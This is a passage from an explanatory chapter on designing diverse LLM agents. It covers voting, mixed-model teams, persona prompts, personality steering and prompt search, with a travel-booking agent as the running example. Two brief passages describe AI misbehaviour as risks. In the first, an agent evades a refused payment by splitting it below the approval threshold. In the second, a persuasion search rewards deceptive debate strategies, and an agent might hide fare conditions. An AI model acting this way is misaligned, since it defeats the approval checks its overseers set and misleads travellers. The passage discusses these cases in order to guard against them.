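Correlation does less damage when wrong answers differ from one another. If two of five agents give the right price for a complicated itinerary and the other three each give a different wrong price, the right price still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason voting can work on open-ended reasoning even when agents are usually wrong. Voting offers no protection when agents are drawn to the same mistake, such as assuming that every fare includes a bag.

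Uniform behaviour can also harm people who never use the agents. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a model ranks highest. If 20 employers decided independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere ($0.75^{20}$). When each employer picked a model at random, around 20 per cent got none, though some of those may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller simulation with one vacancy per employer, however, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because those with offers had more to choose from. Employers did worst when they all used the same model, and best with the latest models, which were accurate but correlated, rather than with the most varied selection.

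This second argument depends on population diversity, specifically on agents making different mistakes. Ten agents could differ in how often they ask questions and how long they search, yet all hold the same false belief about luggage.

### Whether mixed teams do better

Combining different models is an easy way to get different errors, but it can lower quality. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) had several models propose answers and another model combine them, and reported that a mixture of open models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the six different proposers with six samples from the best one, and the score rose from 59.1 to 65.7. The six models scored between 25.4 and 53.1 on their own, so the original mixture had combined the best model's answers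 with much weaker ones. On a combined task where each of three specialist models was best at one part, only two of the mixtures beat repeated sampling, by 0.17 and 0.35 per cent.

These are old models, but the pattern persists in newer ones. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the best member of the trio. Li and colleagues' results show that diversity helps when quality stays the same, and Chen tested this directly. Three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the data, and it was not significant on a mathematics test.

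Chen also shows that when a method selects one of its members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that all members get wrong. Across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, $\beta$ was 5.2 per cent on a set of 330 mathematics problems. This is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Still, a 68th model of the usual kind would probably not solve many of them.

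Other experiments from 2026 compare whole teams of agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. It used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one of its main comparisons sets a mixture of three models against the average of the three working alone. A mixture can beat that average and still do worse than its best member, so a designer needs to see it compared with that member. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams of up to 30 agents debated their answers. Drawing the agents from three model families raised the ceiling on effective team size from 1.18 to 1.86 on one benchmark and from 1.74 to 2.85 on another, so even a large mixed team was worth fewer than three independent agents on these benchmarks.

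Mixed teams can also save money. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team with a larger model checking the work of two smaller ones performed almost as well as a team of three larger models, at 41.8 per cent lower cost. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that mixed teams offered some of the best available trade-offs between cost and accuracy on all five of its benchmarks. However, some pairings did worse on software repair than uniform teams that cost the same.

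Coordination is harder for mixed teams. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a survival game where some tasks require two or more of them to act at the same moment or hand work over quickly. Mixed teams earned more than uniform ones on ordinary tasks but less on those that needed coordination, perhaps because a model can predict a copy of itself more easily than it can predict a different model.

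For the travel company, the evidence supports using a second model of similar quality to check facts such as baggage rules, and using the same model for all agents that must coordinate their actions. If there is a reliable record of the fare conditions, looking them up is better than any vote.

### Simulated people for tests and experiments

Before release, the company could test its agent on simulated travellers. Suppose the agent mishandles people who change their minds after approving a payment, and that 2 per cent of customers do this. Testing on a hundred copies of one typical traveller would never reveal the fault. A hundred travellers drawn at random from a realistic mix would include at least one such person 87 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.98^{100}$), and a designer could guarantee one by deliberately including every known type of traveller.

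Experiments need the same ability to set a simulated person's characteristics. *LLM Agents as Programmable Subjects* (Koley and Thiruvengadam, 2025) compares an LLM agent to a laboratory rat, whose genes, diet and surroundings researchers hold fixed to isolate one cause. The researcher sets the agent's base model, prompt or fine-tuning, tools, memory, environment, constraints and goals, then changes one of these at random, records what the agent does and estimates a trait from the record. One proposed test gives the agent a "clarify" action, varies how much information a request leaves out and counts how often the agent asks for clarification. Another raises the price of using tools to see whether the agent still searches thoroughly.

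Such an estimate is valid only if the record captures enough of the process, the changes are independent of hidden influences, harmless rewording does not alter the trait, and the model stays the same throughout a trial. This approach is close to the programme of observation and experiment that Zhang and colleagues call behavioural science for agents. Koley and Thiruvengadam's paper is an unreviewed proposal, and its main case study is a design without results. It is mainly about understanding agents themselves. The two researchers recommend programmable subjects for prototyping negotiation partners or trying out interface changes, but warn against using them in place of people where judgements are emotional or the stakes are high.

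A varied set of simulated people is a case of population diversity. The argument is weakest when one model plays all of them, because the variety can then come only from that model's repertoire. Its personas may differ only in style. For example, Han and colleagues' agreeable persona changed the model's questionnaire answers without making it more sycophantic. Koley and Thiruvengadam concede that current methods of instilling traits lack the precision and reliability that controlled experiments need. Even matching results can mislead. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found models with similar accuracy in one domain that differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the intended policy.

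Some evidence suggests that personas can change more than tone. Yang and colleagues varied the personas while keeping the pool of models fixed. On school mathematics problems, eight agents with different personas scored 85.7 per cent after debating, against 75.4 per cent for eight with the same persona. With two agents, the varied team scored 0.8 points lower. The percentages are all multiples of 1/126, which suggests a test of about 126 questions, so the loss is probably one question and the gain 13. A better answer to the objection is to check each persona by its actions. Across many runs, a "suspicious" traveller should refuse more payments than a "trusting" one. If both approve the same bookings in different words, the test contains one simulated person instead of two.

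### Another way when one is blocked

An agent that can only search for direct evening flights fails when they are full. If each strategy is unavailable 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an agent with one strategy fails on 20 per cent of trips, an agent with two on 4 per cent, and an agent with three on 0.8 per cent. But strategies can fail together. A strike that closes Lisbon airport stops every plan that starts with a flight from Lisbon, so adding a train to another airport gives more protection than adding a third airline from Lisbon.

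This argument depends on the agent having a repertoire of behaviours. Run-to-run variation gives a weaker version of the same benefit, because an agent that tries again may happen to do something different. If it chooses the alternative in only 10 per cent of attempts, it will need ten attempts on average, while an agent that can switch on request needs one. Koley and Thiruvengadam propose measuring recovery by interrupting long tasks, and researchers have begun to use training experiments to measure how much a larger repertoire helps when conditions change.

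A block may be there for a reason, and an agent that is good at finding another way could respond to a refused payment by splitting it into two smaller ones, each below the approval threshold. More strategies also give a designer more to inspect. Neither problem justifies limiting the agent to a single strategy, but the agent should look for alternatives only when the obstacle is something like a full flight, and stop or ask when it meets a refusal. The harness can help by labelling the two differently and by adding up related payments before comparing the total with the limit.

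### Varying only what may vary

Each of the four arguments supports variation in some behaviour, but not in all of it. Diverse behaviour needs the same fixed limits as adjustable defaults, and Sorensen and colleagues likewise place customisation within a system's guardrails. For example, a simulated traveller may be rude or forgetful, but the conversation must still not include real payment details.

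A designer can state this as two requirements. On the permitted axes, behaviour should vary with the request and little otherwise, which means a small $H(b \mid r)$. On the safety axes, the limit should hold for every permitted request $r$:

$$P(\text{the run breaks a limit} \mid p_r, \theta) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all permitted } r$$

The safety limit must hold for all settings because an average can hide a bad one. If nine settings never break the limit and the tenth breaks it in 10 per cent of runs, the average is 1 per cent, but travellers who chose the tenth setting face ten times that risk. Diversity is responsible only when the designer controls it, because otherwise the designer can neither prevent safety from varying nor know which behaviour a given traveller will get.

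Different safeguards can enforce the same safety requirement. If the same model books the trip and checks the booking, one wrong assumption about luggage can make both steps fail. A rule in the harness or a checker with different weaknesses enforces the same requirement and is less likely to fail when the booking model does.

More choices require more test runs. Three axes with three levels each make 27 settings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one setting breaks a limit in less than 1 per cent of runs, a company needs 299 independent runs without a violation. Doing this for each of the 27 settings takes 8,073 runs. The company can reduce that total by dropping choices that few travellers use.

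## Controlling an agent with a written prompt

The easiest way to offer travellers a choice of settings is to write each setting into the agent's prompt. How much this changes the agent's actions depends on the wording, the model and the task, and the task can matter more than designers expect.

### How a prompt changes an agent's choices

A prompt influences an agent through attention, the mechanism by which the model uses the activations of earlier tokens, including those in the system prompt, to compute the activations of each new token. One line in the prompt can therefore affect every choice the agent makes without changing the model's weights.

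One way to picture the effect is as a shift in the odds. Suppose an agent asks before a payment with probability $q$, and a new line in the prompt adds $\delta$ to the logarithm of the odds. The new probability $q'$ then satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \delta$$

With $\delta = 2$, an agent that asked before 20 per cent of payments would ask before 65 per cent, and one that asked before 2 per cent would ask before 13 per cent. In practice $\delta$ also changes with the history and the rest of the prompt, but even a constant $\delta$ gives very different results when agents start with different rates of asking.

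### Five kinds of instruction

Suppose the designer wants the travel agent to get approval before it pays. The table gives five ways to write this.

| Kind of instruction | Short version | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Trait description | "You are careful with other people's money." | Which actions count as careful |
| Role | "You are a senior corporate travel manager." | What such a manager does, and which of those habits apply here |
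| Concrete directive | "Before each payment, state the price and wait for the user's yes." | What counts as a payment |
| Graded scale | "Your caution about payments is 4 out of 5." | What each number means |
| Worked demonstration | "Example: the user wanted a train to Potsdam. You found a €12 ticket, asked whether to book it, and paid once the user agreed." | Which features of the example to copy |

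The directive leaves the least to interpretation, but it covers only what the designer thought of. It would not stop the agent from cancelling a non-refundable hotel without asking, whereas an agent told to be careful might hesitate. A role brings many habits at once, some unwanted. An agent told to act as a corporate travel manager might favour expensive flexible fares.

A scale makes it easy to request an intermediate level. Demonstrations can show the model what the levels mean, as the worked examples did in Cheng and colleagues' formality tests. But the agent can also infer more from a demonstration than intended. The Potsdam example might lead it to ask about cheap tickets but not expensive ones. Most real prompts mix several of these kinds.

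### The same persona in three stories

A company that writes "you are careful" into an agent's prompt usually hopes the description will work for every task. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) tests this with three text games that have the same structure but different stories. The agent plays a student tracing a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer fixing a computer fault, or a detective investigating a diamond theft.

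Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. The agent can use each source of information only once per stage. Between stages the game clears the agent's context and carries over only its last answer, so an early advantage cannot build up.

The researchers wrote 10 personas based on theories of learning styles. One reads carefully and checks facts, while another learns through conversation. Each persona's personality description was about 80 words long and stayed the same in all three games. The researchers ran every persona on Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, with seven scenarios per game and three attempts at each, for a total of 1,890 runs.

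The story changed the agents' behaviour a great deal. The table shows GPT-4o's actions, averaged over the personas. The remaining actions were moves.

| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Stolen diamond | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models also talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the detective story. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies narrative priors. They suggest that the models learned them from pretraining text, where medical stories are full of consultations and IT stories of documentation.

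For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in each action's share as the persona did. The persona explained more only for the fourth action, moving, and only in Llama, where it explained 25 per cent of the variance and the story 21.

These ratios depend on the personas tested. The researchers avoided direct orders such as "always read before talking" because they wanted to assign personality traits the way practitioners do. More forceful instructions would have explained more of the variance. The computer story also has five characters to talk to, while the other games have seven. This might explain a little of the difference in talking, but not a fall from 29 per cent to 6.

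Within a single story, the personas had clear effects. A classifier trained to identify personas from behaviour in one story was correct for 31.9 per cent of further runs from that story, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In the computer story, it correctly identified 90.5 per cent of the conversational persona's runs. When the researchers trained it on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent.

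The personas may still have been working despite this near-chance result. In four of the six pairings of stories, the classifier labelled between 71 and 97 per cent of all runs as the conversational persona, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the new story's effect on behaviour. A persona could make an agent talk more than average in every story and still be impossible to recognise this way, because the average changes from story to story. For the travel agent, "careful" might raise the approval rate by the same amount for bookings and for refunds, yet a designer who measured the rate only for bookings would predict the wrong rate for refunds.

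Some of these tendencies could be sensible responses to the task. In the computer story, agents that read more succeeded more often, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. Wang and colleagues argue that the tendencies in the other two stories generally hurt performance, but their figures are mixed. In the disease story, the correlation between talking and success was −0.29 for GPT-4o and +0.18 for Llama. In the detective story, the correlation between testing and success was −0.25 for GPT-OSS and roughly zero for GPT-4o. An agent that is already stuck may talk to more people, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that talking caused the failure.

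The stories still affected behaviour when the actions had no meaningful names. In 21 further runs, the researchers replaced "read", "talk" and the other verbs with arbitrary codes. None of the tendencies weakened, and talking in the disease story rose from 31 to 52 per cent of actions. Before running a fourth game, set in a kitchen, they correctly predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the other three (21.3 per cent against 17.7).

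### Behavioural anchors

Some personas carried over between stories better than others. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took 16 measures of behaviour and expressed each persona's value as a distance from the average for that story, in standard deviations. If $\hat b_p^{(g)}$ is the resulting profile of persona $p$ in story $g$, its consistency is the average correlation over the three pairs of stories:

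$$C_p = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{g<g'} \mathrm{corr}\left(\hat b_p^{(g)},\, \hat b_p^{(g')}\right)$$

The conversational persona had the highest average across the three models (0.44), and a persona described as focusing on the big picture had the lowest (−0.13).

The researchers explain the difference by behavioural anchors, which are measures on which a persona differs from the story's average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction in every story. In Llama, the conversational persona had six anchors and the big-picture persona had none. The games offer talking as an action, but no action corresponds to thinking about the big picture. The number of anchors explained 65 per cent of the variation in consistency. Much of this relationship follows from the definitions, because a persona with many consistent deviations will also tend to have similar profiles across stories.

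An experiment on wording provides more direct evidence. The original persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The researchers rewrote it without action words, as someone who "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran each version 63 times on GPT-4o. Consistency fell from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the rewritten version.

That percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels, 5 per cent of the scores exceeded 0.33, so even the original score of 0.22 was within the range of chance. Nearly all the drop came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the stolen diamond, where the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.22. The confidence interval for the overall drop excludes zero but is wide (0.04 to 0.38). The rewritten description is also much more obscure than the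 original, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing action words from the effect of losing plain language.

Wang and colleagues report a similar drop, from 0.86 to 0.37, for a persona that tries to cover every source. But elsewhere in the paper the same persona has a consistency of about zero on GPT-4o, so this second drop is hard to rely on.

The number of action words in a description also did not significantly predict how well a persona transferred. The description of the persona that covers every source has four, but they apply to all the available actions and so favour none. The description of another persona, which skims and moves on quickly, has no action words from the researchers' list, yet that persona was the second most consistent. A useful description has to make one pattern of action more likely than the alternatives, and which descriptions do so varies between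 models.

Direct orders changed behaviour more than personas did, but their effect still depended on the story. In another 63 runs on GPT-4o, the prompt required at least 60 per cent of actions to be of one type. The requested action became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and story, but its share still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. In the detective story, the order to run more tests had no effect, and testing stayed at roughly a fifth of actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the story had already raised testing to its limit, and the rule against using a source twice in one stage may have contributed.

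The study's games are all investigations, and its models are older than those that companies deploy in late 2026, so it does not show how large narrative priors are in today's booking or coding agents. It still gives designers a good reason to test a persona on each task separately.

### Personality and cooperation

In many studies, researchers set an agent's personality with the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used a graded scale to test whether these traits affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector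 gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 10-round games against five fixed strategies, including one that always defects and one that copies the opponent's previous move. The researchers first gave each model a personality questionnaire, then put its scores into the prompt. In another experiment, they set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values.

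Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated. At 5, GPT-4o cooperated more even with opponents that always defected, and so earned less than under any other personality setting. GPT-5 was more selective and lost less. The other traits made little difference, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

These results seem to contradict the earlier experiment by Han and colleagues, in which an agreeable persona did not make models more sycophantic. The wording of the prompt may explain the difference. Sakai and colleagues gave the model a number and a descriptive sentence for each trait. The sentence for an agreeableness of 5 described the model as "highly cooperative and trusting", and one of the two moves in the game was called "Cooperate", so the agreeableness scale worked almost like a directive. The sentence for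 high conscientiousness mentioned organisation and discipline, which don't point to either move. But prompt wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) also made a model easier to exploit by raising its agreeableness through activation steering (*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*).

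The personality text also conflicted with the goal of the game. Without it, GPT-5 often cooperated until the last round and then defected, which earns two extra points against a cooperative opponent. With its own personality scores in the prompt, GPT-5 cooperated almost all the time with opponents that cooperated or returned cooperation, even though the prompt still included the instruction to get the highest possible game score. The study tested only extreme personality scores and the models' own, so it does not show whether an agreeableness score of 3 would produce moderate cooperation.

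### Personality and risk

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, tested more levels of a scale. They asked models for the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of a gamble, such as a 90 per cent chance of $100. From the answers to 56 gambles, they estimated a parameter $\alpha$ that describes how the model values gains. If the model takes the probability at face value, its price for this gamble is

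$$c = 100 \times 0.9^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the price is $90, the gamble's average payout, so the model is neutral about risk. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the model would accept $81 instead of the gamble.

The researchers varied openness on a scale from 1 to 9, describing each level with adjectives and qualifiers. In people, openness tends to go with more risk-taking for gains. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.41 between the level of openness and $\alpha$. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.33 and −0.51, and GPT-4o mini showed no significant change. A designer who tuned this setting on one model and then switched to another could get the opposite effect.

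Even where the direction was right, control was limited. GPT-4o became less averse to risk at higher levels but never sought it. GPT-4 Turbo followed the expected pattern within levels 1 to 3 and within levels 5 to 9, but not across the whole scale. Hartley and colleagues note that the levels within each group share the same adjectives and differ only in qualifiers such as "very". The model apparently treated the two groups as different descriptions, not as parts of a single scale. These models are all old now, and naming a price for a gamble is much simpler than managing risk over a long run.

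### Asking for a whole strategy

A prompt can also ask the model to write down its strategy in advance instead of choosing each move during play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked GPT-4o for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python program. A designer can inspect and test each program before using it, and its behaviour doesn't depend on how the model processes the prompt in each round.

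They compared three prompts. With the first, the model received only the rules and the requested attitude. With the second, it also criticised and rewrote its first draft. With the third, it wrote a strategy for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted it to the game. They collected 25 strategies for each combination of prompt and attitude and played them against each other. The table shows the average points per round against an aggressive opponent.

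| Way of asking | Aggressive strategy | Cooperative strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| With criticism and rewriting | 2.20 | 2.53 |
| Through a realistic situation | 1.65 | 2.08 |

With the basic prompt, the best reply to aggression was more aggression, so a group of aggressive agents could stay aggressive. With the other two prompts, cooperation did better. The request for criticism also made the aggressive strategies cooperate more, although the requested attitude was the same. Wording that seems to concern only the quality of the work can therefore also change the agents' behaviour.

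The neutral strategies performed almost exactly like the cooperative ones, so a designer using the three labels had roughly two behaviours to choose from. Willis and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that GPT-4o leans towards cooperation, and suspect that post-training is responsible.

### Prompts that change during a conversation

A fixed prompt cannot respond when an agent ignores part of it. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, had a program rebuild the prompt before every turn of a discussion, using five components:

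- the task and the agent's persona ($T$)
- a memory of recent turns ($M$)
- passages retrieved from the agent's own documents ($D$)
- an optional template with rules for the reply ($R$)
- weights that set the emphasis on $T$, $M$ and $D$ ($W$)

The program is itself a policy, but its action is a prompt and not a reply. In round $k$, it maps agent $i$'s state $s_i^{(k)}$, which contains the question, persona, recent turns and retrieved passages, to a prompt $a_i^{(k)}$. The language model then turns that prompt into the reply $o_i^{(k)}$:

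$$a_i^{(k)} = \pi_i(s_i^{(k)}), \qquad o_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{LLM}_i(a_i^{(k)})$$

The weights run from 0 to 2. The program converts each weight into one of three written instructions, with boundaries at 0.85 and 1.25, and the model receives only the instructions, not the numbers. For example, a high weight on documents adds an instruction to list at least two pieces of evidence before concluding, while a low weight makes citing evidence optional. Weights of 1.3 and 2 produce the same prompt because both are above 1.25.

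In the adaptive version, the weight on memory rises by 0.1 each round and the weight on documents falls by 0.1. If both start at 1, the instruction about documents weakens in round 2, when its weight reaches 0.8, and the instruction about memory strengthens in round 3, when its weight reaches 1.3. When an agent fails to use its documents, the program adds 0.2 to the document weight in the next round. In round 2, this would bring the weight back to 1 and restore the middle instruction.

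Bo and colleagues tested the method on discussions between three agents, such as a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative debating land use. Each agent ran on a different model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With the light template, agents had to answer directly and give one or two pieces of evidence. With the structured template, they had to sort the earlier arguments into four types before replying. The table gives the averages over 10 rounds, for land use and then for a second topic, education funding.

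| Indicator | No template | Light | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the latest turn | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| Opposes the latest turn | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.22 / 0.07 |
| Avoids repeating itself | 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Uses evidence | 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Stays close to its persona | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.51 |

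The light template roughly doubled or tripled the use of evidence, but the agents also repeated themselves more. The structured template reduced repetition. Bo and colleagues write that it also increased disagreement, but their averages show the least disagreement with this template on both topics. The evidence score only measures whether key phrases from the documents appear in the reply, so a higher score does not show that the arguments got better.

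The components also affected one another. Without a template, raising the weight on documents from 1 to 1.5 increased the use of evidence in the land-use debate from 0.10 to 0.30. With the light template, the same change made no difference, and lowering the weight to 0.5 increased the use of evidence from 0.28 to 0.39, the opposite of the intended effect. More emphasis on the persona raised disagreement from 0.28 to 0.45 without a template, but also increased repetition. Adaptive weights had more effect on when the agents used evidence than on how often they used it.

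The researchers wrote these rules by hand, although a program can also generate prompts. A travel company could use the same idea more simply. If its agent pays for a flight without the required approval, the harness could add a reminder before the hotel booking.

### Writing a prompt for the travel agent

These experiments favour describing actions that the agent can take with its tools. For the travel agent, a designer could replace "you are careful with other people's money" with something like this:

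> Before each payment or cancellation, state the price and the conditions, and wait for the user's yes. If the user has told you to book without asking, skip this step for payments within the budget. Before you pay, list any assumption that affects the price or the use of the ticket. Make two to eight searches for each booking.

A persona can still set the tone of the messages, and a general line about care may help in situations the directives don't cover. But the designer should check whether such a line changes the agent's actions, and remove it if it mainly adds questions that annoy travellers.

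If the company offers a scale, it should define each level by an action. Level 1 could mean asking only above the budget, level 2 also asking above €150, and level 3 asking before every payment. The traveller would choose a number, and the harness would insert only the sentence for that level. The model would not have to interpret "4 out of 5", but the designer would still need to measure the approval rate at each level.

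Those measurements should cover bookings, cancellations and complaints separately, because the same wording can affect each differently. They should also include the agent's searches and stated assumptions, to catch side effects. A new model requires new tests, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

Some requests will fail however clearly the designer writes them, as the order to run more tests did in the detective story. The harness should therefore enforce the traveller's budget even when the prompt is well written.

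## Using prompts to produce a diverse set of agents

Writing prompts by hand works for a few settings, but testing the travel agent on a hundred simulated travellers requires a hundred descriptions. Writing them is slow, and a designer may not think of some travellers who would cause the agent trouble.

A language model can write the persona descriptions instead, but they tend to resemble one another. *The Impostor is Among Us* (Grunske and Kosch, 2025) compared ten personas written by human–computer interaction experts with ten written by a model. Survey participants found the model's personas more informative and consistent, but noted that they tended to follow stereotypes. Longer descriptions may not help, since *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated opinions became more skewed as the model wrote more of each persona. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri,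 Cross and colleagues, 2026) found that even when a model is asked for diverse personas, they usually cluster around stereotypical answers.

Researchers have therefore tried to automate the choice of prompts. Some search for prompts that lead to different behaviour, some select a few agents to represent a known group of people, and some vary how much of the prompt the model receives.

### Quality-diversity search

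Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The designer first chooses the behavioural axes and divides them into cells. Together the cells form an archive, and each can hold one prompt. A program then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the archive at random.
2. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite it.
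3. Run the agent with the new prompt on some test tasks.
4. Measure the agent's behaviour and its quality, such as its success rate.
5. Store the new prompt in the cell that matches its behaviour, if that cell is empty or holds a prompt of lower quality.

MAP-Elites keeps a prompt that scores below the current best if it leads to a new kind of behaviour, whereas a search for the single best prompt would discard it. A later rewrite may improve the weaker prompt.

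Suppose the designer of the travel agent uses two axes and splits each in two. The first is whether the agent asks before at least half of its payments, and the second is whether it makes more than five searches per booking. Quality is the share of 20 test trips that the agent books correctly. The results below are invented.

| Prompt tested | Approval rate | Searches | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
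| Start: "Book the trip efficiently." | 0.1 | 3 | 0.80 | Fills "rarely asks, few searches" |
| Round 1 adds "Before each payment, state the price and wait for a yes." | 0.9 | 4 | 0.70 | Fills "often asks, few searches" |
| Round 2 adds "Compare several fares first." | 0.9 | 5 | 0.85 | Replaces the round 1 prompt |

In round 1, the archive contains only the starting prompt, so the program picks it and tells the mutator to make the agent ask more often. With the new prompt, the agent books fewer trips correctly, but the program keeps the prompt because its cell was empty. In round 2, the program happens to pick the round 1 prompt and tells the mutator to make the agent search more. The agent makes only one more search, too few to reach a new cell, but it books more trips correctly, so the new prompt replaces the round 1 prompt. Two of the four cells are now full. The other two are for agents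 that make more than five searches, and the next round can start from either stored prompt.

### Teams in a simulated kitchen

*Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (Srikanth, Bhatt et al., 2025) uses this method to create pairs of agents for Steakhouse, a cooking simulation inspired by the video game Overcooked. The two agents grill meat, chop onions, wash plates and deliver dishes. Each agent reads a text description of the kitchen, chooses actions such as picking up a plate, and can send messages to its partner. Each also has a short personality prompt, which the search rewrites.

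The behavioural axes were the differences between the two cooks in how often they put meat on the grill, chopped onions and served dishes. In each round, the program picked a random direction, such as more grilling by the first cook, and the mutator rewrote the personalities to match. Each pair played four games, and the program used the median result. For comparison, a language model wrote prompts from the same starting pair without being told the axes or shown earlier successes. Each method tested 100 pairs of prompts.

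The table shows the average share of cells that each method filled in two of the four kitchens. In the forced-coordination kitchen, the cooks work in separate areas and have to pass ingredients across a counter.

| Kitchen | Messages allowed | Search | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | no | 35.3% | 29.8% |
| Open | yes | 34.2% | 24.8% |
| Forced coordination | no | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Forced coordination | yes | 8.8% | 5.2% |

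The search filled more cells than the comparison method in every kitchen, with and without messages. But the comparison method had neither the axes nor the chance to build on earlier prompts, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these mattered. Telling a model what to vary might be enough to achieve much of the gain.

Srikanth and colleagues also had 54 people play in pairs, some talking over Zoom and the rest unable to communicate, and analysed the data from 48 of them. They compared how communication changed four measures of teamwork for agents and for people in each of the four kitchens. The direction of change matched in 12 of the 16 comparisons, against eight expected by chance (p = 0.038). In the forced-coordination kitchen, communication raised people's scores by 24.6 per cent and the agents' by 37.2 per cent. However, its effect on people's scores was not statistically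 significant in any kitchen, so some of the directions the agents matched may be noise. The p-value was also calculated as if the 16 comparisons were independent, although four come from each kitchen. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the agents respond to communication as people do.

The search was better than the comparison method at finding extreme behaviour. It produced pairs in which one cook picked up far more meat than the other, a pattern that appeared in the human data but not in the other method's results. It also produced pairs that behaved like people who had not fully understood the rules. These would be useful for testing a robot that has to work with beginners.

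Some of the prompts were close to direct orders, such as one describing a cook who would "do whatever it takes to keep the grills sizzling". Their directness may partly explain why they worked, since personas that favour particular actions tend to affect behaviour more reliably.

### Debate strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven et al., 2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to debates. Two LLM debaters read a story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it. An LLM judge that has not read the story picks the winner.

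The search starts with 35 strategy prompts, five in each of seven families such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts compete in a tournament and receive Elo ratings. The weaker half of each family is dropped, and a mutator writes replacements based on the survivors. As a check on the method, one family of deliberately inept strategies drops its stronger half instead. The families take the place of cells, but a prompt's family depends on which one the mutator wrote it for, not on how the debater behaved.

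After 20 generations, the evolved strategies outside the inept family had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for prompts that a model wrote from a few examples without any evolution. On the Elo scale, this 132-point gap corresponds to winning about 68 per cent of matches. The evolved strategies were also more varied, with an average distance of 0.366 between their embeddings, compared with 0.296 for the prompts written without evolution. However, these are embeddings of the prompts, so they do not show that the debates were more varied.

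Protecting every family of strategies also preserves some that nobody should deploy. In one run, rationality led for most generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Reedi and colleagues warn that optimising for persuasion alone can encourage deceptive strategies. A search for travel agents could keep an agent that hides fare conditions because it is the best of its family. The designer should therefore reject any prompt that breaks a fixed limit before it enters the archive.

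### Using the archive during a task

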